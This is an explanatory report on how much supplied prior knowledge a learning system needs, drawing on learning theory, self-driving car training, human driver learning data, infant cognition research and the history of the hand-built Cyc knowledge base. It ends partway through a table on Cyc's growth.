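# How much a self-driving car, or any learning system, must be given before it can learn on its own

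## What counts as knowledge supplied in advance

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task through examples or practice, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote for every situation. People still have to choose the program's design, sensors and goal, and they often also give it maps, rules, or recordings of people doing the task well. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this a learner needs.

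Some hold that a learning system needs a large stock of knowledge before experience can add much. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, for example, but has some sixteen years of seeing and moving to build on. Others hold that a simple general method is enough, given sufficient data and computing power, and that built-in knowledge eventually hinders learning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton named this view the "bitter lesson" in 2019. Self-driving cars are the most expensive test of the question so far, because different teams have supplied very different amounts of knowledge for much the same task.

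In this report, supplied knowledge means anything useful about a task that a system has before its own experience of the task begins, whatever its source. A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it has seen the data. The two overlap, but a prior that is false, or an accident of design that nobody chose, is hardly knowledge. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and good supplied knowledge should increase it.

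### Why no learner starts from nothing

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner with no preferences among explanations can only memorise. For example, a program might have to learn when to stop at a junction from three yes-or-no observations: a red light, a waiting pedestrian and a crossing vehicle. There are eight possible situations and 256 possible rules. After the program has been shown the right answer in six situations, four rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the other two. In each unseen situation, two of those rules would make the car stop and two would make it go, so the six examples give the program no basis for choosing. If the program is allowed only rules of the form "stop if any of these things is present", there are just eight possible rules. Three examples, each with a different single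 thing present, are then enough to identify the right rule and settle all eight situations.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the point to every learning method. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that if every conceivable problem counts equally, then for any two methods, the first does better than the second on unseen cases in as many problems as it does worse. This holds even when one method uses cross-validation to choose the candidate that did best on held-back examples and the other deliberately chooses the one that did worst.

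Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reach a similar result by counting. In their example, an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the nineteen possible answers for 0. One of them, the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, returns 9. The preference for 0 over 9 therefore comes from the person guessing, not from the data.

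Ebtekar and colleagues argue that attributing people's preferences to experience or evolution only moves the problem back a step. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function and each killed if it gives a wrong answer. After three days of tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three numbers. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Evolution can strengthen a bias only if the starting population already favored some functions over others, as it would if chemistry produced simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

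These theorems are easy to overinterpret because they give equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of those worlds are random noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data share a great deal of simple structure, so one general learner that favours simple patterns can serve many tasks. They rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them. They also found that language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object on different grounds, arguing that many standard algorithms take a set of assumptions as an input, so the user can supply a new bias for each task and the algorithm needs none of its own.

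Everyone supplies a prior, but people disagree about how specific to the task it should be and whether a person should write it down.

### How much data a fact is worth

Learning theory has a standard formula for the exchange between knowledge and data. Let H be the finite set of rules that the learner is willing to consider, and |H| the number of rules in it. Let ε be the error rate the designer will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance of ending up with something worse. Then the learner needs at most

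(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The reasoning is short. A rule that errs more than a fraction ε of the time gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is smaller than e^(−εm). At most |H| such bad rules exist, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). Set that equal to δ, solve for m, and the formula drops out.

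Suppose 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, all unknown to the learner, determine the right behaviour. There are then 2^1000 candidate rules, so ln|H| is about 693, and the learner needs at most about 69,600 examples to reach an error rate of 1 per cent (ε = 0.01) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). If 900 of the facts are supplied in advance, only 2^100 rules remain, and the learner needs at most about 7,200 examples. At this error rate, each supplied fact reduces the number of examples needed by about 69. The confidence requirement accounts for only about 300 examples in each total.

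The bound depends on several assumptions, most of which hold poorly in driving. The examples must be independent, but successive frames of a video are nearly identical. They must come from the same mixture of situations that the system will meet later, an assumption that fails when a car moves to a new city. Their answers must be correct. The learner must be able to find a rule that fits them all, however much computation that takes. Finally, the true rule must be in H, which means the supplied facts must be true.

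Suppose one of the 900 facts is false, that it decides the right action in 2 per cent of situations, and that none of the 100 open facts can make up for it. Then every rule left in the set errs at least 2 per cent of the time, however much data the learner gets. With luck, the learner will find that no rule fits its examples. A designer who cannot vouch for the facts can use a weaker guarantee, that the learned rule's error rate will be within ε of the lowest in the set. The standard version requires up to 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples, or about 1.46 million here instead of 7,200.

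A mistaken fact does much less harm if the designer holds the facts less firmly. Say the designer gives each of the 900 facts a weight of 99 per cent and its opposite 1 per cent, and the learner picks the rule with the most weight among those that fit the data. At most 1/P rules can have a weight of P or more, so ln(1/P) replaces ln|H|, where P is the true rule's weight. The learner then needs about 8,100 examples if all 900 facts are true and about 8,600 if one is false. A team that treats its road map as a strong hint holds its facts this way, which is less risky than building a car that cannot leave the mapped lane.

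Knowledge supplied in advance can be built into a network's structure, and experiments suggest that it helps less as training data grows. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compares a standard image-recognition network with a version that has quarter-turns built into its structure, so that turning a picture rearranges the network's internal features in a predictable way. Both were trained on nine collections of labelled images, ranging from 3,300 to 262,000 images. The version with the built-in structure was more accurate on all nine, by 10.26 percentage points on average. Its advantage shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in images, and the fitted line reaches zero near 267,000, just beyond the largest collection. When both networks first trained on ImageNet-1K, a general collection of over a million photographs, the structured version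 became 2.84 points less accurate than the standard one. Pretraining (training on broad data before the task itself) had apparently supplied most of what the structure offered. The way the knowledge was supplied also mattered, since training the standard network on randomly turned copies of its images, which conveys much the same fact through data, lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

That result seems to favor leaving knowledge out, but it does not hold everywhere. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale in networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites evidence on both sides and adds that networks with exact symmetry can be hard to train at scale. One possible explanation is that the supplied symmetry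 is exactly true for a molecule, which obeys the same physics whichever way it points, while the orientation of a photograph carries information. This is a guess, and Hölzl and colleagues found that the amount of rotational symmetry in a collection did not predict how much the built-in structure helped. There is no general break-even point that would apply to driving.

### Six kinds of supply

The structure of the learner is the least visible kind of prior knowledge. A network that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image does not have to learn separately what a cyclist looks like on the left and on the right.

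Sensors and descriptions of the world supply facts that the system would otherwise have to infer. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure the distance to a parked van directly, while a system with only cameras must learn to estimate it. A high-definition (HD) map, made in advance, records lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, so a car that carries one has the position of a stop line before the line comes into view.

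Rules specify what the system should do, and rewards define what counts as doing well. A rule might forbid crossing a solid line. A reward function scores behaviour, for example minus one for a collision, and the learner must work out how to avoid the penalty. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey, covers attempts to put traffic law and common sense into driving systems through formal logic, knowledge graphs, reinforcement learning and language models.

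A simulator is a program that stands in for the real world during training or testing. The learner does its own practice there, but people have already written the physics, drawn the roads and decided how other road users can move.

Human examples, which are recordings of people doing the task, are hard to classify. The system trains on them as experience, but a skilled driver has already made every decision in them. It makes sense to count the human skill as knowledge supplied in advance and the hours of recording as experience.

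Earlier learning covers everything a system learned before starting the task, including pretraining, a person's childhood, and the evolution of the species. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adopts a theory from developmental psychology that humans are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space. These assumptions are few and old because evolution can encode in genes only what stays stable over very long periods, so people have to learn about recent inventions such as roundabouts.

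Engineers can often supply the same fact in several ways. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists penalties in the training objective, changes to the network's design and additions to the training data among the usual methods. To supply the fact that a car cannot slide sideways into a parking space, for example, engineers can penalise such paths, build a network that cannot output them, or add training examples that show only possible paths.

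It is hard to judge from skill alone whether a team relied on built-in knowledge or data, or how well the system learns. *On the Measure of Intelligence* explains that a developer can raise performance with built-in knowledge, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or with data. The extreme case of relying on data is a lookup table that finds the nearest stored situation and repeats the stored action. Given unlimited examples of any video game, it could play that game but would fail at a different one. Each case below therefore ends with a short summary of what was supplied in advance, the amount of experience and the result.

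### Ways of training and testing

A policy is the part of a system that turns observations into actions, such as steering or braking. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) names two common ways to train one. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded human actions, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the other players or drivers are copies of the learner. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes past versions of the learner in its definition.

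In an open-loop test, evaluators run the system on a recording and compare its outputs with what the human driver did, so its mistakes don't affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, on a real road or in a simulator, the system's actions change what happens next. For example, a policy might steer the car two centimetres too far left every tenth of a second. In an open-loop test, each frame puts the car back where the human had it, so the score reflects only a series of two-centimetre errors. In a closed-loop test, if nothing corrects the drift, the car is a metre out of position after five seconds and perhaps in the next lane.

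Open-loop tests are common because they are easy to run and repeat. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats their scores only as supporting evidence, because the tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. Closed-loop results from a simulator are also limited, because they depend on how closely the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

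## The teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours

Many people learn to drive fairly safely with about 20 hours of practice. In *Learning From Observation*, a short essay written as 2020 approached, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, compared that figure with the hundreds of thousands of hours that imitation learning needed at the time and the millions that reinforcement learning needed. He concluded that AI researchers were "missing something big" and suggested it was background knowledge. Babies can hardly act on the world, but they spend months watching it and learn to predict what it will do. LeCun repeated the 20-hour figure in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), where he proposed machines that would, much like babies, learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next.

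LeCun gave no source for the 20 hours and did not say which driving systems he had in mind or how well they drove. Governments and road-safety researchers have better figures for human learners.

### How long people take

Twenty hours is on the low side. By March 2025, 48 American states and the District of Columbia had laws on supervised practice, and they usually required 50 hours on top of any lessons with an instructor, according to *Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement*. Oregon requires 100 hours from learners who skip driver education. Maryland requires 60 from most learners but only 14 from those aged 25 or over. In Britain, the government's driving agency used to tell learners that people took 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice on average, a figure the insurer Collingwood repeats in *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*. The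 agency dropped the average from its campaign while it consulted on a minimum learning period, according to *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period*.

Legal minimums for driving practice don't measure how long learning takes. In *Learning to Drive Safely*, Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) found no evidence behind the amounts lawmakers had chosen. They estimate that learning basic control of the car (steering, stopping, keeping in lane, reversing) takes about six hours, based on one of the few studies of the subject. Learning to judge what other drivers are about to do takes much longer, and nobody knows how much practice it needs. New drivers improve most in their first 1,000 miles and six months of driving alone, then more slowly for years.

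Crash records show the same curve. Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2014), in *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience*, linked licences to police reports for 410,230 people first licensed between the ages of 17 and 20. The table gives crashes per 10,000 drivers in a single month.

| Month since licence | All drivers | Licensed just after turning 17 | Licensed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
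| 1 | 229 | 256 | 169 |
| 6 | 169 | 170 | 161 |
| 12 | 140 | 139 | 109 |
| 18 | 116 | 108 | 120 |
| 24 | 98 | 86 | 102 |

The monthly rates for drivers who started just after turning 17 add up to about 21 crashes per 100 drivers in the first year, so a teenager with a new licence is not yet a good driver.

Age and practice both matter. Among people who had just turned 18, those who had held a licence for a year crashed 33 per cent less often than those in their first month. People first licensed at 20 had a first-month crash rate about a third lower than those first licensed at 17, but the gap had almost closed by month six. Three more years of ordinary life seem to have worked like a prior, which matters most when data are scarce. These are rates per driver, though, so people who drove less would look safer, and people who wait until 20 may differ in other ways.

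A smaller study put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. MedlinePlus Magazine's *Keeping teens safe behind the wheel* reports that they were eight times more likely to have a crash or near-crash in their first three months with a licence than in their last three on a learner's permit. The rate did not fall over the first year, according to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*. This differs from the New Jersey results, perhaps because near-crashes change differently over time than crashes do, or because 90 drivers are too few. The jump after licensing makes sense because an adult had supplied some of the skill during practice by choosing the roads and watching for hazards.

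A generous estimate is that a young driver needs 50 hours with a parent and another 1,000 alone before the crash rate settles down. That total is about 50 times LeCun's figure of 20 hours, but still at most about a hundredth of his figure for imitation learning, so the correction does not remove the gap.

### Counting the years before the first lesson

The more serious objection is that the count of hours starts too late. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June, argues that people don't learn to drive in 30 hours but are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower task. On this view, LeCun compared only the last stage of a person's learning with all of a machine's training.

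A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. If all of those hours count as training, the hundreds of thousands used for imitation learning are roughly two to ten times as many, and the millions used for reinforcement learning are at least ten times as many. This comparison still understates the difference, because the machines' hours were all spent driving and almost none of the teenager's were.

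The essay also estimates a child's visual input in bits. A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the essay adds only a fifth for it, which gives 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that comes to about 300 terabytes, some 15 times the information in the text used to train a large open language model. At the same rate, 50 hours of driving practice would add less than a thousandth to that total.

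A little direct evidence suggests that earlier experience shortens the learning. Ehsani, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Influencing Learner Permit Duration*, followed 90 Virginia learners, who held a permit for about ten months on average. Those who had already driven other vehicles, such as golf carts, tractors and ride-on mowers, tended to get their licences sooner. The correlation was modest (−0.30), and the researchers attributed it mainly to keenness to drive.

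In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, rejects the idea that childhood closes the gap. He estimates that even with 16 years of physical intuition included, a teenager has seen 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Whether that holds depends on what is counted. The LessWrong essay puts Tesla's customers at 10 billion miles with the company's supervised driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,700 teenage lifetimes. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles make about 6.7 million hours, or some 75 lifetimes, though its billions of simulated miles would bring the total close to Patel's range. Miles driven are also a poor measure of training data, since neither company needs to train on every mile its cars cover.

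### Whether any known algorithm could do the same

The LessWrong essay cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, as someone who sees the gap as a sign that much better algorithms remain to be found. In the comments, Byrnes agreed that 30 hours of practice and Waymo's training data are not comparable, because the teenager has already spent years learning about the world. He proposed a fairer test, in which any general learning algorithm known today would spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes is sure that it would not drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built a self-driving car this way, far more easily than Waymo and Tesla built theirs.

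This argument is better than the one about 20 hours, because it allows the machine an equivalent of the teenager's childhood. Its weak step is the inference from "nobody has done it" to "nobody could". The essay's author replied that the resulting network might be too big for a car. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) at four bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, so if a synapse is worth one parameter, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger than the largest network that memory could hold.

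The author also estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent that learns from few trials, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is 350 times a learner's 50 hours of practice but only a fifth of the waking hours in a teenager's life. Nobody has tested the forecast, but if it is right, a machine could match a person on less total experience.

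The author partly agrees with Byrnes, conceding that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new situations. They disagree about how strange those ideas will be and how much computation they will need. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, whereas the author expects that learning from less data will take more computation.

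Byrnes also objected to counting bits. By his recollection, vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data that the senses send to the brain. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly needed, a point Patel also makes. This is strong evidence against explaining general intelligence by the volume of sensory data, but much weaker evidence against explaining how people learn to drive that way, because driving requires sight. Blind adults may have all the reasoning a driver needs, but that doesn't show whether 16 years of watching moving things helps a sighted person learn to drive.

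### Whether a bigger network would need less data

If the brain's size explains its thrift, larger networks should learn from less. Patel replies with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, usually known by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, is fitted as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the model's number of parameters, D is the number of words or word fragments it trains on, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes computation in proportion to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which makes the size term, A/N^α, 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term, B/D^β.

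If N grows without limit, the size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. The data can then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and points out that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than these models, so on this curve no increase in size would be enough to match them.

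In a car, the onboard computer limits the network's size, N, while a fleet can keep adding to the data, D, so the size term may account for most of the remaining loss. In that case a larger network could cut the data needed by far more than a factor of 10, and no number of extra miles would let the smaller one match it. The LessWrong essay makes this argument in suggesting that driving may need better hardware in the car as well as more data. Both arguments use a curve fitted to text, which may not describe driving at all.

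### What people bring to a new task

Two sets of experiments with video games come closer to measuring the value of what people already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), took that knowledge away piece by piece. They started with a simple platform game, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and reaches a goal. Then they made versions that each hid one kind of cue:

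- Plain blocks replaced meaningful pictures, so a key no longer looked like a key.
- Decoy blocks made it hard to tell which things were objects.
- Textures in the background hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- Things that did the same job looked different from one another.
- The whole game lay on its side, so gravity no longer pulled downwards.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* reports that the individual changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers hid the main visual cues to objects at once, the time to finish the game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves. A reinforcement learning agent driven by curiosity, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, hardly slowed down when the meanings, the objects or the usable surfaces disappeared, because it had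 never used them. It did slow down when similar things stopped looking alike.

A tenfold slowdown probably understates how much people's prior knowledge helps them, because even in the hardest version of the game they could still see edges, find their way around a space and assume that things stay put when out of view. But some of the changes mislead players as well as hiding information from them. A player who expects to fall down the screen and instead falls sideways has to unlearn that expectation, which takes time that a player with no expectation would not need.

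In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave a program the assumptions that people seem to have. Their agent, EMPA, starts by assuming that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some of them pursue goals, that events happen when objects touch, and that some condition ends the game. As it plays, it works out which particular rules fit what it has seen. It plans its moves by simulating the game under the most likely rules, and it takes some actions just to find out what an unfamiliar object does. On 90 games in the style of the old Atari console, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play.

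EMPA had two advantages that no self-driving car has. Its input was a description of the objects in the game, so it didn't have to find them in an image. The games were also all written in one small formal language, and EMPA framed its guesses in the same kind of language, so the true rules were always among the candidates. As the last section showed, that greatly reduces the number of examples needed. A commenter on the LessWrong essay cited EMPA as support for the essay's argument, and another objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system and so reveals little about what deep networks could learn. The objection seems right, because EMPA shows how much prior knowledge helps a learner that has it, but not how a learner could acquire it.

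### Inborn or learned

LeCun argues that babies learn how the world works by watching it. According to Meta AI's summary of his view, they learn in their first months that the world has three dimensions and that hidden objects still exist, and at around nine months that unsupported objects fall. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke argue that much of this is inborn "core knowledge".

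The classic experiments measure surprise by how long a baby looks. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge, with a box standing in its path. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the hidden box stood than when it stopped against the box. They evidently expected the box to still be there. But they had already had five months to watch objects, so the result alone can't show whether they learned that expectation or inherited it.

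Experiments on animals can test how much experience is needed to understand objects, because researchers control what the animal has seen. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) raised newly hatched chicks alone with one small object, to which each chick became attached as if to a companion. They hid the object and offered the chick two screens, only one of which was tall enough, wide enough or slanted enough to conceal it. The chicks consistently went to the screen that could be hiding the object. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did the same. So in at least one species, some knowledge of how objects behave requires very little experience. The result may not carry over to humans, whose babies are helpless for far longer and so have more time to learn.

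Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading AI model. It is actually about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his case. Each of its 3 billion positions holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to store. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning that happens within each lifetime.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more exact version of the calculation in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. A full wiring list for the brain's roughly 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, around 600,000 times too few.

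Zador nevertheless concluded that most of what animals can do is innate. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. In his account, the genome contains compact rules for growing a brain, and its small capacity favours rules that are general and useful. The calculation shows that the genome can't list every connection, but it could still hold a few powerful assumptions, because these take up little space. The 1,000 yes-or-no facts of the earlier worked example would fit in 125 bytes. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to build such a fact into living tissue, where the expectation that objects persist has to connect with whatever the visual system uses to represent an object.

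*Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), by Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues, tests whether watching alone can be enough for a machine. Their network, V-JEPA, is trained on ordinary video with parts hidden. It learns to predict the missing parts in its own compressed description of the scene, rather than pixel by pixel, and is given no rules about objects. The researchers then used the same method as the studies of babies. They showed the network pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, as when an object vanishes behind a screen, and checked whether its predictions were less accurate for the impossible one.

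On one standard test, V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Systems that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video as input, did little better than chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of unique footage still beat chance. V-JEPA was weaker on tests that depended on exactly how objects collide, which is a drawback for using it in a car.

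So a learner can acquire object permanence from video without anyone building it in. This doesn't establish that babies acquire it that way, and the evidence from chicks suggests that some animals don't. V-JEPA also had help from its designers, who chose a form of prediction that ignores unpredictable detail, and from the people who filmed the videos, who had already pointed their cameras at things worth watching. For someone building a car, how people come by this knowledge may matter less than whether a machine can learn it from cheap, unlabelled footage, and at least part of it can be learned that way.

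### Supply, experience and result

Most of what a teenager needs to learn to drive comes from evolution, which provides a brain and an unknown number of useful assumptions, and from some 90,000 waking hours of experience. The teenager also has a rulebook, an adult in the passenger seat, and roads and signs designed for human eyes. Learning basic control takes about six hours of driving, typically followed by 50 to 70 hours of lessons and supervised practice, then months of learning alone. The new driver can legally drive on almost any road, with roughly a 2 per cent chance of a crash in the first month and less than half that monthly chance after two years.

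## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

A teenager spends about sixteen years picking up the everyday knowledge that makes driving quick to learn. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to give a machine similar knowledge by having people type it in. His project, Cyc, began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved to a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. It is the most thorough test so far of the view that a learner needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much on its own.

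Cyc has nothing to do with cars, but Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, draw the same contrast as LeCun between how much practice machines and people need to learn to drive. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone.) LeCun, though, wanted machines to pick up background knowledge by watching the world, not to have it entered by hand.

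### Why Lenat expected learning to come second

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) sets out the reasoning, concluding that a program does a hard task well mainly because of its specific knowledge, and only secondarily because of how cleverly it reasons. Edward Feigenbaum, of Stanford, had helped build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, C20H43N, there were 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut the list to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry cut it to 1,284,792, and further chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for reading a different measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, then left a single candidate.

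Picking one structure out of 43 million takes about 25 bits, or 25 well-chosen yes-or-no facts. But some of those bits came from the measurements, since a rule for reading a spectrum is useless without the spectrum. So Dendral is good evidence that knowledge lets a program get more out of its data, but weaker evidence that knowledge supplies most of the information.

The "thresholds" of the title are amounts of knowledge. A program needs a minimum amount to state a problem properly. Beyond that, each added rule helps more than the last until the program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner. In many narrow jobs, reaching that level takes only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules. About as many again take the program most of the way to expert level, and rules added after that mostly cover rare cases.

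Programs of this kind failed abruptly outside their subject. One built for skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on general knowledge or on analogies with very different situations, so Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a machine would need to know what almost everyone in a culture knows, such as that water flows downhill.

They did not think the machine could learn this for itself. Lenat had already written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that made discoveries in mathematics and other fields and then ran out of ideas. He blamed how little they had started with. Learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, as Lenat (1995) put it, so a program that knows little will learn slowly. The plan therefore had three stages:

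1. People enter a broad base of knowledge by hand.
2. Once the program knows enough to understand ordinary language, it learns faster by reading and by talking to people.
3. When it reaches the limits of human knowledge, it continues by running its own experiments.

The move from the first stage to the second depends on two rates. Hand entry adds knowledge at a roughly constant rate of h facts a year. Suppose that reading adds facts at a rate of r × K, where K is the number of facts the program already has. Reading then overtakes hand entry when K reaches h/r, and growth is exponential from there. If r is small, that point may be too expensive to reach. If reading depends on some skill that entered facts do not provide, r is close to zero and reading never overtakes hand entry. Lenat and Feigenbaum had not measured r. They drew the curves as a hypothesis and proposed to test it by building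 the system.

They estimated that a base of under a million "frames", each an entry for one concept, would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade to build, which put the crossover in the mid-1990s. They expected the system to have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge after about another decade of reading. The figure of a million came from several rough counts. For example, an encyclopedia of 30,000 articles with 30 concepts each gives 900,000, and four new long-term memories an hour for the 200,000 hours before adulthood gives 800,000. They thought between 20 and 50 per cent of the total would be enough.

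Lenat and Feigenbaum also listed tasks for which the approach might be useless or even harmful, including perception, movement and some tasks with tight time limits. Driving involves all of these. They proposed describing such activities in enough detail for the system to reason about people doing them. Such a system could work out what happens when a driver falls asleep but could not steer a car.

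### How Cyc stores a fact and draws a conclusion

Cyc's staff write each fact or rule as an assertion in CycL, a formal logical language. To find what is worth entering, they read ordinary text and ask what the writer took for granted. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". The staff then record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and generalise where they can, in this case to the rule that animals have heads.

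General rules greatly reduce the number of assertions people must enter. Listing which of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing exclude each other, as moose and mice do, would take roughly a hundred million assertions. Cyc's staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

Almost every assertion in Cyc is true only by default. Teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers mostly don't, though one recovering from an injury may. Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and generally prefers the more specific arguments. Each assertion also belongs to one or more contexts, which limit where it holds. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one, and a rule about driving on the left would belong in a context for Britain but not France.

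Lenat and Marcus work through a short piece of reasoning. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Nothing in the description mentions a smile, but Cyc can use six stored rules:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
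- People smile when something makes them happy.

The first two rules together imply that the parent loves the daughter. The parent saw the daughter walk and therefore knows that she did, and since she had never walked before, this was an accomplishment. It therefore made the parent happy, and the parent smiled. To find this chain, the program assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. The chain then explains the answer.

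Five of the six rules have exceptions. If each of those five held 95 per cent of the time and the exceptions were independent, the conclusion would hold in at least 77 per cent of cases, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77.

A general-purpose program for this kind of logic is very slow when it has millions of rules to search. Cyc's general reasoner failed to finish on more than a million queries in a row, and around 2013 the staff switched it off. More than 1,100 specialised reasoners now do the work, up from 20 in 1989. One works out chains of locations in advance, so that it can confirm in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc is too slow on a new problem, the staff ask human experts how they solve it quickly, and often write another reasoner. People have therefore had to supply many methods of reasoning by hand as well as facts, although in 1987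 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected facts to be the bottleneck and thought the methods were already well enough understood.

### Forty years of entry

Liu's *Cyc* (2025) reconstructs the project's history from papers, talks, press reports and archived web pages. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The date when it was supposed to start learning on its own kept changing.

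| Year | Assertions | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 million | Enough knowledge by 1995 for learning to take over |
| 1995 | 1 million, re-entered in a new language | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The base 95 per cent ready |

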